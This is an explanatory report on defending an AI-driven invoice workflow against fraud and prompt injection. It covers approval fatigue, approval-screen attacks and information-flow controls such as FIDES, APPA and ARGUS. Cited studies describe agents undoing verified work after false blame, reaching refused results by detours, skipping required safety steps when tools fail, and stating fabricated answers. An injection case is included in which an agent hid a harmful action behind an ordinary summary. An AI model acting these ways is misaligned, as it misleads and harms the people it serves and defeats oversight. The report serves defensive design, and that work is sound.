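The record has to cover the terms of a deal as well as the other party's identity. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) describes a seller that has the right web domain and payment address and delivers a real service, but charges 30% more than its listed price. That payment would pass an identity check. In the invoice workflow, the agreed price should come from the purchase order.

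Somebody has to keep records up to date, because an outdated record makes the workflow reject true claims. This is why the notice of new bank details is hard to check. Its sender claims that the company's record was correct but no longer is, and the company has nothing on file that can show whether this is true.

Agents often handle this situation badly. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by giving them work that was already correct, then falsely blaming that work for a later problem. The evidence against this accusation was in systems the agents couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. Instead, the agents damaged the work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 48.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, the worst of the 14 models. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that a website had no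 replacement security certificate, then removed the existing one and took the site off its secure connection.

Mao and colleagues then tried requiring agents to present new, independently checkable evidence before undoing verified work. In tests with two of the models, this cut the share of damaging runs from 41.9% to 13.2%. The share fell to 11.9% when software blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action again. The invoice workflow can use the same rule for supplier records, but ordinary code should decide what counts as evidence.

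All the accusations in that study were false, so it doesn't show how many genuine corrections the rule would block. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) describes a fairer test that challenges agents both when the user is right and when the user is wrong. An agent that never changes its decision would resist every manipulation but also reject every valid correction.

### Confirm through a known channel

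For new bank details, the missing evidence usually has to come from the supplier. An employee can phone the number that was on file before the notice arrived and ask the supplier to read out the new account number. Calling a number printed in the notice doesn't verify the change, because a fraudster could answer. A fraudster could also answer a reply to the e-mail, or even a new message to the address on file if they control the supplier's mailbox.

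The phone number needs protection too. A fraudster could send new contact details in March and new bank details in May, and the company would then call the fraudster to confirm the account. The company should therefore use the old contact details to confirm any change to them.

Confirming claims by phone takes little time overall when the claims are rare. If a company receives 100 notices of new bank details a year and each takes 20 minutes to confirm, the calls take about 33 hours. Calling about each of 50,000 invoices would take more than 16,000 hours. The company should therefore save phone calls for claims that could redirect a lot of money, and check ordinary invoices against purchase orders.

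### Require separate authors

Several documents that agree can look like strong evidence even when one person wrote them all. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) asked models to judge invented claims about invented people. phi4, a small open model, accepted 21% of the false claims when given a single report and 90% when given three identical reports under different outlets' names. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was less affected by exact copies, but it accepted every false claim when the three reports were worded differently.

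Telling a model that reports are copies doesn't reliably help. When a note identified the reports as reprints of one story, phi4 hardly changed its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, true or false.

Removing the copies before the model read them worked better. In a simulated stream of news, Metales and colleagues showed each model only one report from every group of detected copies. This reduced the share of copied lies that the four models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims by at most 4.2 points. It had no effect when the attacker reworded each copy, because the software detected copies by comparing text.

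A simple rule that accepts any claim with two apparently separate sources did worse. It accepted 57% of the copied lies and only half of the true claims, since many true claims had just one source. The software recognised 92% of copies, so the chance that it missed at least one of ten was

*1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57*

and a single missed copy was enough to look like a second source. An attacker could therefore improve the odds by sending more copies.

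A company should count authors using its record of origin, which is more reliable than comparing text, and should do the same when software takes a vote over passages. The software should also ignore a document's own claim about its source. For example, it should treat a letter that says it comes from the supplier's bank as the word of whoever sent it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to a statement, even when nothing in the input proves the claim.

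Requiring evidence from separate authors delays or rejects honest claims that only one person can support. It also fails when two sources agree to tell the same lie, which Metales and colleagues leave as an open problem.

### Cap what one document can change

*TrustJev* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limits how far outside evidence can move a model's decision. The model first scores each option using only the company's policy. It then reads the evidence, which can raise or lower each score by at most a budget *β*. The model sets this budget without seeing the evidence, so an outsider can't increase it.

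Suppose the policy puts one option ahead of the next best by a margin *m*. At worst, the evidence lowers the leading option by *β* and raises the other by *β*. The leading option therefore stays ahead whatever the evidence contains if

*m > 2β*

This guarantee covered every test case where the policy alone determined the answer, but none where the answer depended on the evidence. That limit is unavoidable, because evidence can only inform a decision if it can change it. The model still answered about 99% of the evidence-dependent cases correctly when they contained injected instructions, but those attacks left the relevant facts unchanged, and the model isn't designed to detect false facts.

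Using ordinary code to limit the consequences is more useful against lies. For example, a company might refund a customer up to €5 once a month without evidence. A false claim then costs the company at most €5, however persuasive it is. However, honest customers who are owed more have to provide evidence or wait.

A cap can also work in only one direction, for example by letting an outside report make a security incident more urgent but not less. This rule would have prevented the five violations in Wu and colleagues' test if incidents had started at the highest level their other evidence supported. However, it would also let outsiders fill the urgent queue with false alarms. Xu and colleagues mention this risk in a system where subsidiaries submit alerts to headquarters and could exaggerate a routine one to get help sooner.

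### Let the model abstain

A model that has to choose between "true" and "false" will sometimes guess, so the workflow should offer a third answer, such as "not enough evidence", even though each abstention adds a case to someone's queue. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) treats abstention as a decision about where to send a case. The case can go ahead automatically, go to a person who reviews it with the model's help, or go to a person for full review.

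The right threshold depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the model is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong and *c* the cost of a review. If a review always finds the right answer, the workflow should go ahead without one only when the expected loss is smaller than the cost of the review:

*(1 − p)L < c*, or equivalently *p > 1 − c/L*

With a review that costs €20, a €50 refund needs a probability above 60%. An €8,000 payment needs one above 99.75%.

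The probability must also be accurate, but a model's stated confidence may not be. TypeSafe trains Jev so that answers with a stated probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time, but a company would have to check this on its own cases. Gabani reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation, and none reported whether the models' probabilities were accurate.

False evidence can also make a model more confident. In Wu and colleagues' test, planted documents caused six wrong executions, all with low confidence scores (0.19 to 0.29), so a threshold would have caught them. But when the false text was in the developer's instructions, 30 of the wrong decisions had scores of at least 0.8. Metales and colleagues found a similar effect after adding "Unsure" as a possible answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "Unsure" 89% of the time when given one false report, but accepted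 every false claim when given three differently worded ones.

Having the model abstain when its confidence is low therefore works best against weak or conflicting evidence, and may fail against a careful forgery. For high-stakes claims, the software should also make the model abstain whenever a specified piece of evidence is missing, however confident the model is.

### Decide on the changed bank details

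In the invoice workflow, the model judges only that the notice announces a change of bank details, not whether the notice is true. The most the notice can do is make the payment service hold the supplier's payments while the change is unconfirmed. The e-mail, its attachments and any reminders count as one source, so sending more of them has no further effect.

The software then prompts an employee to phone the supplier and shows the contact number from the old record. The employee enters the result through a tool that the workflow can't use.

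| Result of the call | New account number | Supplier's payments |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier reads out the same number | The employee marks it as verified | Resume, to the new account |
| The supplier reads out a different number | Stays unconfirmed | Stay on hold |
| The supplier denies changing banks | The employee rejects it | Resume, to the old account |
| Nobody answers | Stays unconfirmed | Stay on hold |

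The company can reduce the delay for honest suppliers by asking them to announce changes well before their next invoice is due.

A dishonest employee at the supplier could still give their own account number on the call. If the company's bank can check whether an account belongs to a named business, that check adds evidence from a separate source. It would expose an account in the employee's own name, but might miss one opened under a company name similar to the supplier's.

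## Use human approval where it adds protection

Phoning the supplier about its new bank details protects the company because the employee gets information the e-mail can't provide. In most human approval, the agent pauses, a screen describes the next action, and an employee approves or rejects it, often knowing only what is on the screen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found this kind of approval in 15 of 21 agent systems and rated it the most mentally demanding control for users.

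### What a reviewer can catch

A reviewer can catch an action that doesn't fit the task. If injected text makes the workflow try to pay a hotel while it is processing an invoice for printer paper, the hotel's name should alert the reviewer. Reviewers may also know things that aren't in any record, such as that half the paper arrived wet.

A harmful action is much harder for a reviewer to catch when it looks routine. On most screens, a payment to the usual supplier for the usual amount looks the same whether the account number belongs to the supplier or to a fraudster. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which an attack counted only if the harmful action was related to the agent's task and the agent's final response hid what had happened. In one successful attack, the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user an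 ordinary summary of their e-mails. A reviewer therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's account of what it is doing.

Reviewers also need to understand what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 failure reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which covers 695 incidents, also includes failures that an approval step would have missed.

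### Approval fatigue

People who answer many approval requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The largest test of it comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code, a coding agent, and partway through each session replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

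Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers rejected only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but notes that the automated check still missed 11%. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than employees handling real money. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

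Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to run individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. They may reject many plans because they dislike the approach, not because they have spotted a danger. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a few substantial questions than with many small ones.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about approval requests from agents. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

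*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, it was 70%, compared with 43% of the others. The survey can't establish cause, but it gives a company little reason to expect that training on prompt injection will fix its approval process.

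People can do better when there are few requests and the wording is plain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Some may have approved the lounge pass because they liked the idea, so not every approval was necessarily an oversight.

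Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the requests that went beyond the task, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision to a moment when the user may be less careful. Where the company already knows the answer, it should write it into the rule. For example, the workflow should never pay an unconfirmed account, so nobody should be asked to approve such a payment.

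A company that buys an agent should also test when it actually asks for approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most either interrupted users often or left decisions to an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control. When Claude's chatbot was set to "Needs approval", the software sometimes approved actions, such as creating a draft e-mail, without asking the user.

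### Count the interruptions

If each approval request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, a good defence should reduce the number of requests as well as block attacks. Kolluri and colleagues developed two measures of this and used them to test Prudentia, their planner based on FIDES.

Suppose an agent attempts *n* tasks. Let *cᵢ* be 1 if it completes task *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *vᵢ* be the number of times it needs a person during that task. The intervention load is the total number of human interventions on completed tasks:

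*load = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ*

The other measure is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* interventions each:

*TCR@k = (number of tasks with cᵢ = 1 and vᵢ ≤ k) / n*

For example, if an agent completes three of four tasks, with zero, one and three interventions, its load is 4. Its completion rate is 25% with no interventions allowed, 50% with up to one allowed per task, and 75% with up to three.

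The next table shows results on AgentDojo with o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. The basic agent needs a person's approval for every consequential action. The other three need it only when an action would break the information-flow policy.

| Agent | Intervention load | Completed with no interventions | Completed with unlimited interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% | 62.5% |
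| Basic with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% | 62.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 64.3% |
| Prudentia | 16.4 | 59.1% | 69.8% |

Adding labels to the basic agent removed about a third of the human interventions without changing how many tasks it could complete. The labels allowed the software to verify that more actions complied with the policy, so nobody had to approve them.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies misstated how much such defences reduce performance. Those studies tested the defended agent with nobody to ask for approval, but let the undefended agent take any action, as if a person had approved everything. In the table, this means comparing 50.1% for FIDES with 62.5% for the basic agent, an apparent loss of 12.4 percentage points. FIDES leads by 50.1% to 24.3% when neither agent may ask for approval, and by 64.3% to 62.5% when both may ask without limit. The drop from 98.8%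 to 52.5% in the banking tests of FIDES comes from the same kind of uneven comparison.

This argument assumes that an undefended agent would otherwise need approval for every consequential action. A company that lets its agent make payments unsupervised would see the full drop in completed tasks, although working this way carries a risk that the completion rate doesn't measure. With GPT-4o, some of the drop remains even when the agents are compared on equal terms. FIDES completed 56.3% of tasks with unlimited interventions, compared with 72.2% for the basic agent.

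The load alone can mislead because it ignores tasks the agent fails. On GPT-4o, FIDES had a load of 7.8, partly because it completed few tasks. Prudentia needs a capable model. On GPT-4o it completed fewer tasks without help than FIDES did (42.5% against 50.3%), but on GPT-5 its load was 7.3, compared with 41.3 for FIDES and 52.0 for the basic agent.

No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues instead assumed that a reviewer would approve every legitimate request and stop every attack, which looks optimistic given the results from Claude Code. The figures are therefore best read as counts of interruptions, not as evidence that the interruptions would work. They also don't include the time each decision takes.

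### Endorse data or approve calls

Prudentia reduces interruptions partly by changing what it asks. An ordinary approval covers one tool call, while an endorsement covers a piece of data.

Kolluri and colleagues describe an e-mail with a to-do list of ten items, each of which requires a consequential action. If the planner reads the e-mail without an endorsement, the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the e-mail first, that one decision lets the agent carry out all ten items by itself. When the agent only has to report what an e-mail says, it needs neither an endorsement nor approval, because no consequential action follows.

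Endorsing an e-mail once, instead of approving each of the ten actions it lists, is worthwhile only if the user checks the e-mail first. If a hidden line adds an eleventh action, a user who approves each action has a chance to notice that it isn't on the list. Once the user endorses the whole e-mail, the software treats the hidden line as trusted and doesn't request approval for the extra action. A careless endorsement can therefore remove protection for the rest of the task, and checking a long e-mail may take as long as approving ten short requests.

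The company can limit this danger by endorsing as little as possible. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an agent that sorts incoming e-mails into a small set of categories and endorses only the category. Likewise, in the invoice workflow, the company can endorse only the confirmed account number.

Kolluri and colleagues considered a similar shortcut for private data, in which the user would approve a document once for wider release. They left it out because whether to share private information depends so much on the situation, and kept approval for each message. The invoice workflow should also require approval for each message if it ever needs to send a supplier something from an internal file.

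### Work out the staff time

Suppose the company receives 2,000 invoices a day, each invoice leads to two consequential calls, and the software sends 10% of those calls to an employee who spends two minutes on each. The daily work is

*2,000 × 2 × 0.10 × 2 minutes = 800 minutes*

or about 13 hours, which is nearly two full-time jobs. The share of calls sent for review makes most of the difference:

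| Share of calls reviewed | Reviews a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,000 | 133 |
| 10% | 400 | 13 |
| 1% | 40 | 1.3 |

Fast review saves time but can miss unrequested actions. Participants in Yan's study who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that speed, 400 reviews would take less than an hour, but the participants let through 40% of the actions that nobody had asked for.

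Even if each review took two minutes, two employees would each handle 200 a day, four times the number after which the Claude Code testers missed nearly everything. Their attention might last longer, since checking an invoice is different from approving a command. But *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) is probably right to treat a reviewer's attention as limited, and 400 requests a day would use it up quickly.

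The company should require human approval where an employee can find out something the software can't. A new account number should go to an employee, who can phone the supplier to confirm it. So should an invoice for more than the order, because the employee can ask the colleague who placed the order. An invoice that matches its purchase order and is payable to a verified account doesn't need approval, because a reviewer could only repeat the comparison that ordinary code has already made.

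Attackers can also send many suspicious documents, hoping to tire reviewers into approving one. The software should therefore group requests by supplier and sender, so that 30 notices about the same account create one review.

### What the approval screen should show

Attackers can target the approval request itself. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which untrusted text gets into the request and pushes the dangerous detail out of view, or makes the agent summarise the action misleadingly. The user then misunderstands what they are approving.

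One proposed solution for agents that operate websites is an approval card that ordinary code builds from the pending action. It shows the real recipient, amount or file, and whether each value came from the user's request or from the web page. The card appears in a part of the browser that web pages can't alter. The action runs only if the user approves it and the software confirms, just before running it, that nothing has changed.

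In 24 test scenarios, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never with it. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card. A program stood in for the human reviewer, so the test shows that the card contains the information needed to stop these attacks, but it doesn't show whether tired employees would use that information.

European payment law has a similar rule for online payments. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* requires that the payer see the amount and the payee, and that the approval code be valid only for that amount and payee. A code for paying one company €800 can't be used to pay it €8,000 or to pay a different company. The invoice workflow should also cancel an approval if the account, amount or supplier changes before the payment is made.

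For a change of bank details, the screen could show the following:

| Information | Source |
|---|---|
| The effect of approving, such as "all future payments to this supplier will go to a new account" | Ordinary code, from the pending change |
| The supplier's name and current account | The verified supplier record |
| The payments on hold and their total | The payment system |
| The phone number to call | The supplier record from before the notice |
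| The sender's address and the date of the notice | The company's mail server |
| The supplier's explanation | The e-mail, as plain text with a warning that it is unconfirmed |
| Whether and until when the company can reverse the change or recover a payment | Ordinary code, from the bank's terms |

Only the explanation comes from untrusted text, and the employee shouldn't use it to decide whether the notice is genuine. The screen should leave out any recommendation from a model that has read the e-mail, because the e-mail may have influenced the recommendation.

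The table leaves out the new account number so that the employee has to enter it. The employee types in the number the supplier reads out on the phone, and ordinary code compares it with the one in the notice. This prevents approval by simply clicking a button, although an employee with access to the inbox could still skip the call and copy the number from the e-mail.

Salerno and colleagues also recommend that software not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. Even after twenty approved changes of account, the next one should still require a phone call. The researchers also suggest letting users show whether they are rejecting a single action or the whole approach behind it.

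## Keep the process running after a block or a failure

When the payment service holds the invoice with the new bank details, the company still owes the supplier money. The supplier will send reminders, and an employee who wants to help may pay through the bank's website, where none of the workflow's checks apply. Lian, Tsai and colleagues found in *From Denial to Detour* (2026) that agents also sometimes reach a refused result by another route.

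A refusal should therefore block the effect, here money reaching the unconfirmed account, for the rest of the task. Lian and colleagues tested software that records each refused effect and leaves general troubleshooting advice out of its refusals. With this defence, none of the four models caused a refused high-risk effect, and they recovered from ordinary technical faults in 82% of runs, compared with 83% without it. The defence works only if the software can recognise the effect whichever tool would cause it. That is fairly easy for payments if one service holds the only credential for the bank.

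The software should also make its refusals clear. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents in 2,100 runs in which a tool failed. The agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs, and 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. Tools that returned partial data caused the most false answers, while outright refusals tended to make agents report that they had failed. If the payment service can't find a verified account, it should refuse outright instead of returning a partial record.

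### How one e-mail can block the rest of a run

Suppose an agent handles 20 invoices in one run and reads the first supplier's e-mail directly. Its conversation is then untrusted, so information-flow control blocks payment of the other 19 invoices as well. Microsoft lists this as a current limitation of its Agent Framework, where the rest of a run stays untrusted unless the untrusted item is explicitly dropped. The framework can turn each block into an approval request, but one e-mail could then make every later payment wait for an employee's approval.

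An agent can't clear a refusal by fetching more documents, because joining labels never raises trust or adds permitted readers. The extra documents may make the label more restrictive.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove this in *APPA* and then ask what could clear a refusal. Their system, Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra (APPA), enforces labels much as FIDES does but also gives a blocked agent approved ways to continue.

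### Check the call, then check its result

Before a tool runs, APPA computes the label the conversation would have afterwards and checks that label against the policy. This matters for tools that read and send in one call. In one test task, a tool opens a confidential finance document and e-mails it to a lawyer outside the company. The agent has read nothing confidential before the call, so a check of its current label would allow the e-mail. APPA first adds the document's restrictions, finds that the lawyer isn't a permitted reader, and refuses the call before the tool opens anything.

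A tool may return something that doesn't match its description, so APPA also checks the result before the model sees it. This can't undo an e-mail the tool has already sent, but it keeps the agent's label correct for its next action.

Unlabelled data from a tool counts as "unknown". The agent can keep working with it until a sensitive action depends on it. Approved code must then assign a label, within a limit set in advance, or the action fails. This is safer than Microsoft's default of trusting unlabelled data.

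### Offer permitted ways forward

When APPA refuses a call, it lists the steps that would make the call acceptable. These depend on the reason for the refusal:

| Reason for the refusal | Example | What can clear it |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient may not read the data, or the data isn't trusted enough | A reply to a supplier draws on a file with internal notes | Approved software removes the notes, or someone with authority approves this one message |
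| A required step is missing | Nobody has recorded the delivery | The agent or an employee completes the step |
| An action allowed only once has already happened | The company has paid the invoice | Someone with authority makes an exception |
| The call would restrict what the agent can do later | The agent wants to open a supplier's e-mail | The agent accepts the restriction, or reads the e-mail in a separate branch |

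Unlike ordinary troubleshooting advice, each of these suggestions complies with the policy instead of bypassing it. APPA finds them by searching the finite set of steps that the company has registered. If those steps contain a permitted route, APPA finds it; otherwise, it reports that there is none. It can't find a remedy for a problem the policy doesn't describe, such as an expired password at the bank.

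Some blocked calls can run only if an authority approves an exception. The authority can be an employee, a fixed rule or another model, and the company decides in advance what each may approve. An approval covers one exact call, including all its arguments, and expires when the call runs, so the agent can't use it to pay the same supplier twice.

The approval also does not change any labels, so it is narrower than an endorsement. A model acting as an authority can still make a bad decision, but only within the limits the company has set.

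### Read untrusted text in a disposable branch

APPA's other way to avoid getting stuck is to open untrusted text in a temporary copy of the agent. For the supplier's e-mail, this would take four steps:

1. The main agent fixes the form of the answer before anyone reads the e-mail. It might ask for an amount and one of four kinds of message.
2. The software starts a branch with a copy of the conversation and its current label. A fresh label would be unsafe, because the branch could then send out private data that the main agent had already read.
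3. The branch reads the e-mail. Its own label becomes untrusted, while the main agent's label doesn't change.
4. The software checks that the answer has the agreed form, which can't include free text, passes it to the main agent and discards the branch.

A quarantined model does a similar job, but a branch can use tools and take several steps, such as opening an attachment and comparing it with the purchase order. Discarding a branch doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an e-mail. APPA records these actions in a log shared with the main agent, so that the main agent can't repeat one that the policy allows only once.

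The branch's answer may be false, as a quarantined model's may be, so APPA keeps it untrusted unless the company has explicitly decided to trust that kind of answer. An accounts department might trust the branch to identify what kind of message it has read, but it shouldn't trust it to supply an account number.

### How well APPA worked

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash). In half the runs, they told the agent to take shortcuts and to follow instructions it found in documents, which made the test severe. They scored the results with ordinary code that checked what the agent had changed or sent.

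One suite, Bench-Corp, has 20 office tasks with several steps each, such as sending each employee only their own performance review. APPA completed 87% to 91% of runs, depending on the model and instructions, slightly fewer than the 90.0% to 92.5% completed by control versions without the protection. No attack succeeded against APPA in 600 runs, while attacks succeeded in 30.0% to 39.5% of the control runs.

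If the 600 runs were independent, this result would be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.5%, at the 95% confidence level. But the runs repeat the same 20 tasks, so they are weaker evidence of how APPA would handle new tasks.

The researchers also removed parts of APPA and ran the corporate tasks again with GPT-5.6 Luna. Blocking alone still stopped every attack, but task completion fell from 88.0% to 56.5% without branches and to 35.0% without the remedies.

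The other suite, AgentThreatBench, is an existing set of 24 tasks covering poisoned memory, hijacking and data theft. The next table compares APPA with two set-ups based on FIDES. The first tracks labels and enforces policies, and the second also hides untrusted text and uses a quarantined model. Each range covers the three models, with and without the instruction to take shortcuts.

| System | Bench-Corp: completed | Bench-Corp: attacks succeeded | AgentThreatBench: completed | AgentThreatBench: attacks succeeded |
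|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPA | 87–91% | 0% | 64.2–76.7% | 0% |
| FIDES, labels and policies | 36–45% | 26–35% | 55.8–74.2% | 0–30.8% |
| FIDES, with hidden text | 36–46% | 27–35% | 24.2–74.2% | 0–25.0% |

APPA did worse on the memory tasks. Under normal instructions, it completed 71 of 150 runs across the three models, while the FIDES set-up that only tracked labels completed all 150. The FIDES set-up didn't check what passed from memory to the user, which helps explain its perfect score. When the instructions encouraged shortcuts, that set-up let 103 of 150 memory attacks succeed. Some of APPA's failures come from the scoring. In three of the ten memory tasks, APPA usually gave a correct answer without the exact phrase the scoring code required. These three tasks account for 14 or 15 of the 21 to 33 failures in each group of 50 runs.

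The comparison with FIDES needs caution because Kravchenko and colleagues designed Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's mechanisms and wrote the policies for the FIDES set-ups themselves. Those policies lacked several rules the tasks depend on, including rules that specify exact recipients, require earlier steps or allow an action only once. These set-ups did badly, but a FIDES system with more detailed policies might do much better.

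There is also a commercial interest. The paper's contact address is at Archestra, which sells security software for agents and lists three of the paper's authors, including its chief executive, on its founding team page. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the chief executive says its platform guarantees complete protection against data leaks. The paper, however, states that a finite number of runs without a successful attack doesn't prove that attacks are impossible.

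The researchers left out AgentDojo, partly because GPT-5.6 Luna resisted every attack in 160 of its office runs without any defence. AgentDojo's tasks also tend to end once the agent has read something and acted on it, so a defence can leave the agent unable to continue afterwards without scoring any worse. In an accounts department, that defence would delay the next invoice.

### When a safety step fails

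A workflow can also lose its protection when something breaks. Suppose the company's agent must check the delivery records before it pays, and the warehouse system is down. If the agent works around the check to finish the job, it may pay for goods that never arrived.

In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave seven models tasks with a required safety step, such as backing up a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it, or checking access rights before querying a database. In some runs they made the safety step fail temporarily, and in others they introduced faults at random. They then checked files, uploads and queries to see whether the agent had taken the sensitive action without the required protection.

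Agents lost the protection after a fault in 41 of 249 runs with targeted faults (16.5%), compared with 9 of 247 runs with random faults (3.6%). Part of the difference is due to agents encountering faults at different rates in the two groups. In 39 of the 50 runs where the protection was lost, the agent still completed the task, so checking only the finished work would not have revealed the problem.

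Agents also left out a required protection in 84 of the 251 runs where nothing failed (33.5%). Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025, and their results varied widely. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with targeted faults, while GPT-4.1 mini skipped it from the start in 25 of 36. A company can't assume that an agent that has read a written procedure will follow it.

Better error messages didn't reliably help either. In another experiment, agents kept planning unprotected actions in 68 runs after receiving valid proof that the safety condition wasn't met.

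### Tie each condition to the effect

Ma and colleagues built a system called ARGUS that attaches safety conditions to effects instead of to steps in a plan. Where a plan might specify "call the scanner, then upload", ARGUS would require that no file leave the company unless a valid scan covers its current contents and destination. If the scanner fails, the agent may use another one, but it can't avoid the condition by choosing a different upload tool.

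For each action *a*, ARGUS works out which conditions apply and whether it has current evidence for them. The action may run only if

*{conditions that apply to a} − {conditions with valid evidence} = ∅*

so that no condition remains unmet. A failed scan leaves the scanning condition unmet but doesn't cancel a permission the agent already has. If somebody edits the file after a successful scan, the evidence no longer matches it and the agent needs another scan.

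The agent can submit an alternative plan, which ARGUS tries out on copies of the files. The trial catches actions in the wrong order, such as changing a file before backing it up, which leaves a backup of the changed file instead of the original. ARGUS checks the conditions again immediately before each real action, because a file or a permission may have changed since the trial.

In a separate test of 864 runs with four models, the researchers compared agents without protection, agents whose actions ARGUS could only block, and agents that also received trusted guidance on how to meet the missing conditions. There were 97 losses of protection without ARGUS and none in the 576 runs with it. A correctly built check should achieve this if every sensitive action passes through it.

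When the safety step failed, the guidance helped some models complete many more tasks. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Qwen Plus gained less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro already completed nearly everything with blocking alone. The agents ran only 21 plans that ARGUS had approved in advance, so most of the benefit probably came from telling the agents what was missing rather than from the trial runs. A company could therefore start with clear refusals and conditions on effects, and add a plan checker later.

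The researchers also connected ARGUS to a simulated payment system. In one case, a fee rose from 20 to 21 after approval. The new fee was within the permitted limit, but ARGUS required a new approval because the payment no longer matched the approved one. In 112 scripted cases across four kinds of task, the permission behind an action had expired, changed or become impossible to check. Checking the permission again just before acting stopped all 112 actions, while a version that relied on the earlier permission stopped none. No model chose the steps in these cases, so they test the enforcement code but not how an agent would plan payments.

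### Hold the payment and continue the rest

*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) separates the choice of a recovery action (try again, make a new plan, restore an earlier state or stop) from permission to take it. In the invoice workflow, the planner can propose an action, but ordinary code should decide whether to allow it. Restoring an earlier state can correct a supplier record that the workflow changed by mistake, but it can't reverse a payment that has already left the bank.

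A hold should stop only the action in doubt. If a supplier's new account number is unconfirmed, the workflow can hold the payment but still match the invoice to the purchase order, record the debt and send the supplier an acknowledgement with fixed wording. Processing each invoice in its own run or branch also keeps one hold from delaying other invoices.

| What went wrong | What can continue | What ends the hold |
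|---|---|---|
| The new bank details are unconfirmed | Matching the invoice and recording the debt | An employee confirms or rejects the change by phone |
| The delivery records are unavailable | Matching the invoice to the order | The records return, or an employee checks with the warehouse and records the delivery |
| The invoice exceeds the order | Payment of the undisputed part, if the contract allows it | The supplier corrects the invoice, or purchasing staff amend the order |
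| A payment request timed out | Payments for other invoices | The payment service establishes whether the money went out |

Each hold needs a named employee, a reason and a deadline. The company can estimate how many invoices will be waiting by multiplying the number held each day by the average number of days they wait. If 20 go on hold each day and each takes two days to resolve, about 40 will be waiting at any time. A reminder from the supplier can move an invoice up the queue, but it must not release the payment.

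Some payments can't wait until a broken system is fixed, so the company should set up a manual route in advance to keep employees from improvising one. The employee should normally use the same payment service as the workflow, with the same verified account and limits. If that service is down, the employee can pay through the bank, using the account number from the verified record and having a colleague check the payment. Before paying, they should mark the invoice as "being paid manually" in a record that the service reads when it restarts. Otherwise the workflow may treat the invoice as unpaid when it restarts and pay it again.

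### Retry without paying twice

A timeout leaves the outcome of a payment request unknown. The bank may never have received the request, may have paid but had its reply lost, or may still be processing it. Sending the request again could pay the supplier twice, but abandoning it could leave the supplier unpaid.

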